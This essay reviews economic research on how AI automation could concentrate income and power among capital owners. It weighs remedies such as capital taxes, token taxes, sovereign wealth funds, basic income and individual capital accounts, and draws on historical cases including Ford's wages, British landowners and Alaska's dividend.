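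### Would the gap keep growing?

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, each addition was less useful. The return on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. This stops happening once machines can work without people.

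Suppose one family has ten times as much capital as another, and both earn 10% a year. If the richer family reinvests 80% of its income and the poorer one 40%, their capital grows by 8% and 4% a year. After 50 years the richer family has 66 times as much. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns, which would widen the gap further, because many of the fastest-growing companies are private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

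Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because investors could quickly shift their money to low-tax countries. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all new money into a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel accept that governments could tax spending instead, but a flat tax on spending would leave ownership concentrated, so people would have an income without control over anything that produced it.

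Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, labor's share of income can fall to zero only if capital always earns enough to justify building more of it. Rapid progress makes that harder because it also makes older chips obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers require a 3% return, each new machine must earn at least 33% of its price a year.

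Albrecht objects that if the tax keeps savers from getting the return they want, they will spend their money instead. Less capital then gets built and wages fall, possibly by more than the tax raises. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40, and an elasticity of substitution of 1. The government taxes capital income at 30% and gives all the revenue to workers. If savers insist on the same return after tax as before, capital eventually shrinks by 45% and output by 21%. Wages fall to about 47 and the payments add about 9.5, so workers end up with about 57 instead of 60. A global tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend their money instead of saving it.

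This objection is serious while most people still live on wages. It is weaker in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where capital always earns more than savers require. A moderate tax there would slow growth without stopping it, and workers would have little wage income to lose.

*Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2024) models who becomes an owner of capital. Anyone can save, but some people earn better returns than others. If automation is slow, the people with better returns hold the capital and everyone else lives on wages. If it is fast, workers start investing too, but they earn lower returns, so their spending grows more slowly than the owners'. Letting people buy shares is therefore not enough to keep workers from falling behind the owners.

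In this model, capital's share of income approaches 100% if

θ ÷ (1 − σ) > A − δ − ρ

Here θ is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A is what a unit of capital would produce in a fully automated economy, δ is depreciation, and ρ is the return savers want for waiting. Using US data for 1970 to 2019, Bond and Kremens estimate the left side at about 1.7% and the right side at 4.8% or more. Automation would have to be nearly three times as fast for the left side to exceed the right. These estimates are reassuring about the machines of those decades, but they are a poor guide to AI that improves as quickly as today's.

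Bond and Kremens also compare two ways of guaranteeing workers a minimum share of national income. The government can tax capital and pay workers a basic income, or it can slow automation down. When A is 15%, σ is 0.5 and the guaranteed share is 20%, their estimates for the other settings give annual growth of about 2.8% with the tax and 1.6% with slower automation, compared with 4.3% if the government does nothing. The tax reduces growth much less, but Bond and Kremens assume that the government keeps paying the basic income. Slower automation would also preserve some of the workers' own leverage, which the model doesn't count as a benefit.

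### Do owners need workers as customers?

Many people think owners can't let workers become poor, because somebody has to buy the products. Third Bit's *When the Algorithm Comes for You* gives the usual example, Henry Ford, whose employees had to earn enough to buy his cars.

Henry Ford's workers had leverage because he needed their labor, not because they might buy his cars. In 1914 he raised basic pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day, probably because workers kept quitting. In 1913 he had to hire more than three people to keep each job filled, and higher pay made them stay. The raise cost him roughly $800 a year per worker, and a Model T cost around $500, so he would have lost money on the raise even if every worker had bought a new car every year.

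An economy needs buyers, but they don't have to be workers. Suppose one company owns solar farms and another owns robot factories. The first buys robots to build more solar farms, and the second buys electricity to make more robots. Their owners buy yachts, security and medical research from other automated firms. If wages fall by $1 billion and profits rise by $1 billion, total income is unchanged, and sales fall only if the owners neither spend nor invest the money. Trammell points out that a single owner who never runs out of uses for capital could in principle push capital's share of income toward 100%.

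Some owners would lose sales if people lost their wages. A discount supermarket needs customers with modest incomes, so its shareholders would have reason to support payments to people without work. But if they funded the payments themselves, they would get back only part of each dollar as sales, and owners of shipyards or data centers would get back almost nothing.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops a more careful version of the customer argument. In its model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings but shares the loss of the worker's spending with its competitors.

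Suppose seven firms compete. A task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay elsewhere. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales, but the firm that automated it loses only $5 of that. Installing AI also gets harder as a firm automates more, adding $1 to the cost of the next task for each percentage point already automated. Each firm then automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would profit most if each stopped at 35%.

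Firms can't easily agree to stop automating, because each one gains by automating no matter what the others do. An unconditional basic income doesn't help, since it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. A tax of $30 per automated task would make each firm bear the full loss its automation causes, so it would stop at 35% of its tasks.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue convincingly that competing firms can automate more than is good for their own shareholders, but they don't establish that owners as a group need workers' spending. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent 90% of their profits there, the same formulas would put automation at 48%, much closer to the best level for profits. The model also counts money that owners spend in other industries as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the problem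 would be worse in a model with many industries, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all of them, but owners also spend profits from one industry in the others.

The basic model also holds output fixed. The firms sell the same amount at lower prices, so part of their loss is a gain for anyone who still has money to spend.

Even if the trap is real, it gives workers very little leverage. Warning an employer that layoffs will lose it customers has little force, because that loss falls mostly on other firms. Workers who have already lost their income also can't threaten to stop spending it.

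### Votes without work, and wealth without control

Pensioners are the largest group of people who live mostly without selling labor, and democracies treat them well. About three-quarters of older Americans voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. When President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for early retirees in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against penalizing them. In July 2024, a new British government withdrew a winter heating payment from about 10 million pensioners. Its party did badly in local elections the next spring, and the government restored the payment for most pensioners in June 2025.

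*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) cites payments to the elderly and disabled as a reason not to assume that people without valuable labor will lose all support. It is probably the best reason available, but pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population would lack. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owner of a robot factory doesn't expect to become an unemployed clerk. Many people also feel that pensioners have earned the money.

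Votes also count for less when a government depends on someone who can refuse to lend or invest. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, despite its many elderly voters, because its creditors required budget savings. AI owners who could move their machines abroad might have similar power over governments.

British landowners are a test case for wealth without political control. They dominated Parliament until the 1880s. Three reforms weakened them: the secret ballot in 1872, limits on campaign spending in 1883, and the extension of the vote to most farm laborers in 1884. From 1911, the House of Lords, where many of them sat, could no longer block budgets and could only delay most other laws.

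The landowners remained rich for a long time. In Ireland, where tenants had refused to pay rent, the government lent tenants the money to buy the land instead of confiscating it, and after 1903 it paid landlords a bonus for selling. The handloom weavers had asked for compensation and got none, so owning property clearly helped. But Parliament could now tax the landowners' wealth. The top estate tax rate rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949.

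Cheap American grain had also been pushing down farm rents since the late 1870s, so politics explains only part of the landowners' decline. Their property still outlasted their control of Parliament by decades, partly because many other people owned property and wanted it to be safe. If every household owned a few AI shares, those shares might be protected for the same reason. The tax rates suggest that shareholders would still be wise to keep the vote.

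### Why a promise of income may not last

Suppose machines can't yet replace workers, and a strike would cost owners $50,000 per worker. To prevent one, the owners promise to pay each worker $40,000 later, when machines will do all the work. By then, a strike would cost the owners nothing. Breaking the promise would cost them only what courts, voters or crowds could still inflict, say $10,000 per worker. Because that is less than the $40,000 they promised, the owners don't pay.

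This is the commitment problem. Workers who foresee it should value the promise at $10,000, because it is worth no more than breaking it would cost the owners. They would do better to accept $30,000 in cash while they can still strike. They could also ask for shares that will pay $40,000 in the second period. If seizing those shares would frighten every other shareholder and cost the owners $45,000, the owners won't seize them. If that cost later drops to $35,000, the owners will gain by seizing the shares, just as they would by breaking the promise.

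The problem hurts owners too, since workers who don't believe them may strike now. So both sides have some reason to look for an arrangement that neither can easily undo.

Trammell and Ho point out that a promise can also last because people punish those who break it. A rich person who cheats on taxes today faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying partly because they would be punished too if they cheated. This arrangement could in principle continue after labor loses its value, but only if the wealthy kept policing one another.

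Trammell and Patel suggest the ability to destroy as another source of power, since people who can no longer stop production might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. In a comment under the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that such people would be a danger to the state, which would then have a reason to want fewer of them. The reply is persuasive. Strikers threaten to withhold useful work, so the other side wants them back, but people whose only leverage is violence give a government more reason to watch them than to keep them content.

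### Which arrangements are hardest to revoke?

Most proposals for sharing the income from AI fall into four groups.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machines | How a government could end it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash payments | Private owners | Cut them in a yearly budget |
| Tax on AI use | Private owners | Repeal it, or spend the revenue on something else |
| Public fund or public compute | The government | Sell the assets, or keep the income |
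| Individual capital accounts | Account holders, within limits | Stop new deposits, or seize existing accounts |

**Cash payments.** A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum without conditions. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimates that profits from AI could fund one worth 11% of GDP once AI is about five to six times as productive as existing automation. In the United States that would be roughly $10,000 a year per resident. The estimate doesn't address whether anyone could make AI's owners share those profits.

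Alaska's oil fund dividend has the longest record. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution protects the fund's principal, but only an ordinary law sets the formula for the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend anyway, leaving $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend needs legislators' approval every year, regardless of the formula. In 2025, legislators approved $1,000, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation.

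Alaskans kept the vote throughout these cuts. The dividend competes for money with schools and other services that the same voters want, and the state has no income tax. The fund is intact, at $85 billion according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, an interview with a supporter of similar funds for AI. The constitution has protected the fund's capital much better than politics has protected the payments. In November 2025, the Marshall Islands began a national basic income of about $200 every three months, also relying on an investment fund.

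**Taxes on AI use.** *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill customers. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charges for tokens. Cloud providers would check the count. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

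The tax would apply only to AI used by final customers, not to AI that businesses use to make something else. This exemption avoids discouraging investment, but the tax would raise little if automated firms mostly sold to one another. It would also do nothing to stop the layoffs in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, because firms there use AI in production.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters have more influence now. But a government that later lost the incentive could repeal the tax, or keep it and spend the money on itself, as rentier states can do with oil revenue.

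IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund under a seven-member commission. The fund would pay the public directly, and the government would get votes and board seats. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money would go to housing and other public needs. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

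The idea has support outside the left. President Trump has discussed government stakes with AI companies, and CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a national wealth fund and robot taxes in April 2026. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. But the stake gives the government little control, because it has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

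Public ownership can also turn a government into an ally of the companies. Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, warns that a state that profits from AI has an incentive to loosen regulation and allow companies to exploit workers and users. A fund that paid dividends would give voters some of the same incentive.

Governments can own computers instead of shares. In September 2025 California passed a law to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant mainly for research and new companies. At its planned scale, it would give residents neither an income nor much leverage. A much larger public system might give them leverage, because companies that depended on it would lose output if the state withheld compute. But officials would decide when to withhold it, so citizens would have that leverage only as long as they could vote the officials out.

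**Individual accounts.** RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* argues that transfers last only while they are politically convenient, and that a government can't take back an ownership stake as easily. British experience supports this. From 2005 the government put at least £250 into a savings account for each new child. A new government ended the scheme for children born from 2011 onward but let existing holders keep their accounts.

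Other governments have been less careful. Argentina's elected government took over the country's private pension funds in 2008, and Hungary's took most of its citizens' private pension savings in 2010 and 2011. Both needed money. Seizing an account in a person's name is harder than cutting a dividend, but that hasn't always stopped governments.

The United States adopted a version of these accounts in July 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, in funds that invest in American companies, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. If the deposit grew 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 by then, and a 4% return on that is less than $100 a year. An account would need to be several hundred times larger to replace a wage. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so children whose parents have money to spare will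 benefit most.

Small shareholders also have little say in what a company does. Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen a piece of valuable equipment with a switch that could shut it down, redirect it or destroy it. They admit the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous. But it would restore something close to the power to strike, because people could stop production without working in it. Owners would have little reason to accept such switches once they no longer needed workers, so people would have to secure the switches while strikes could still disrupt production.
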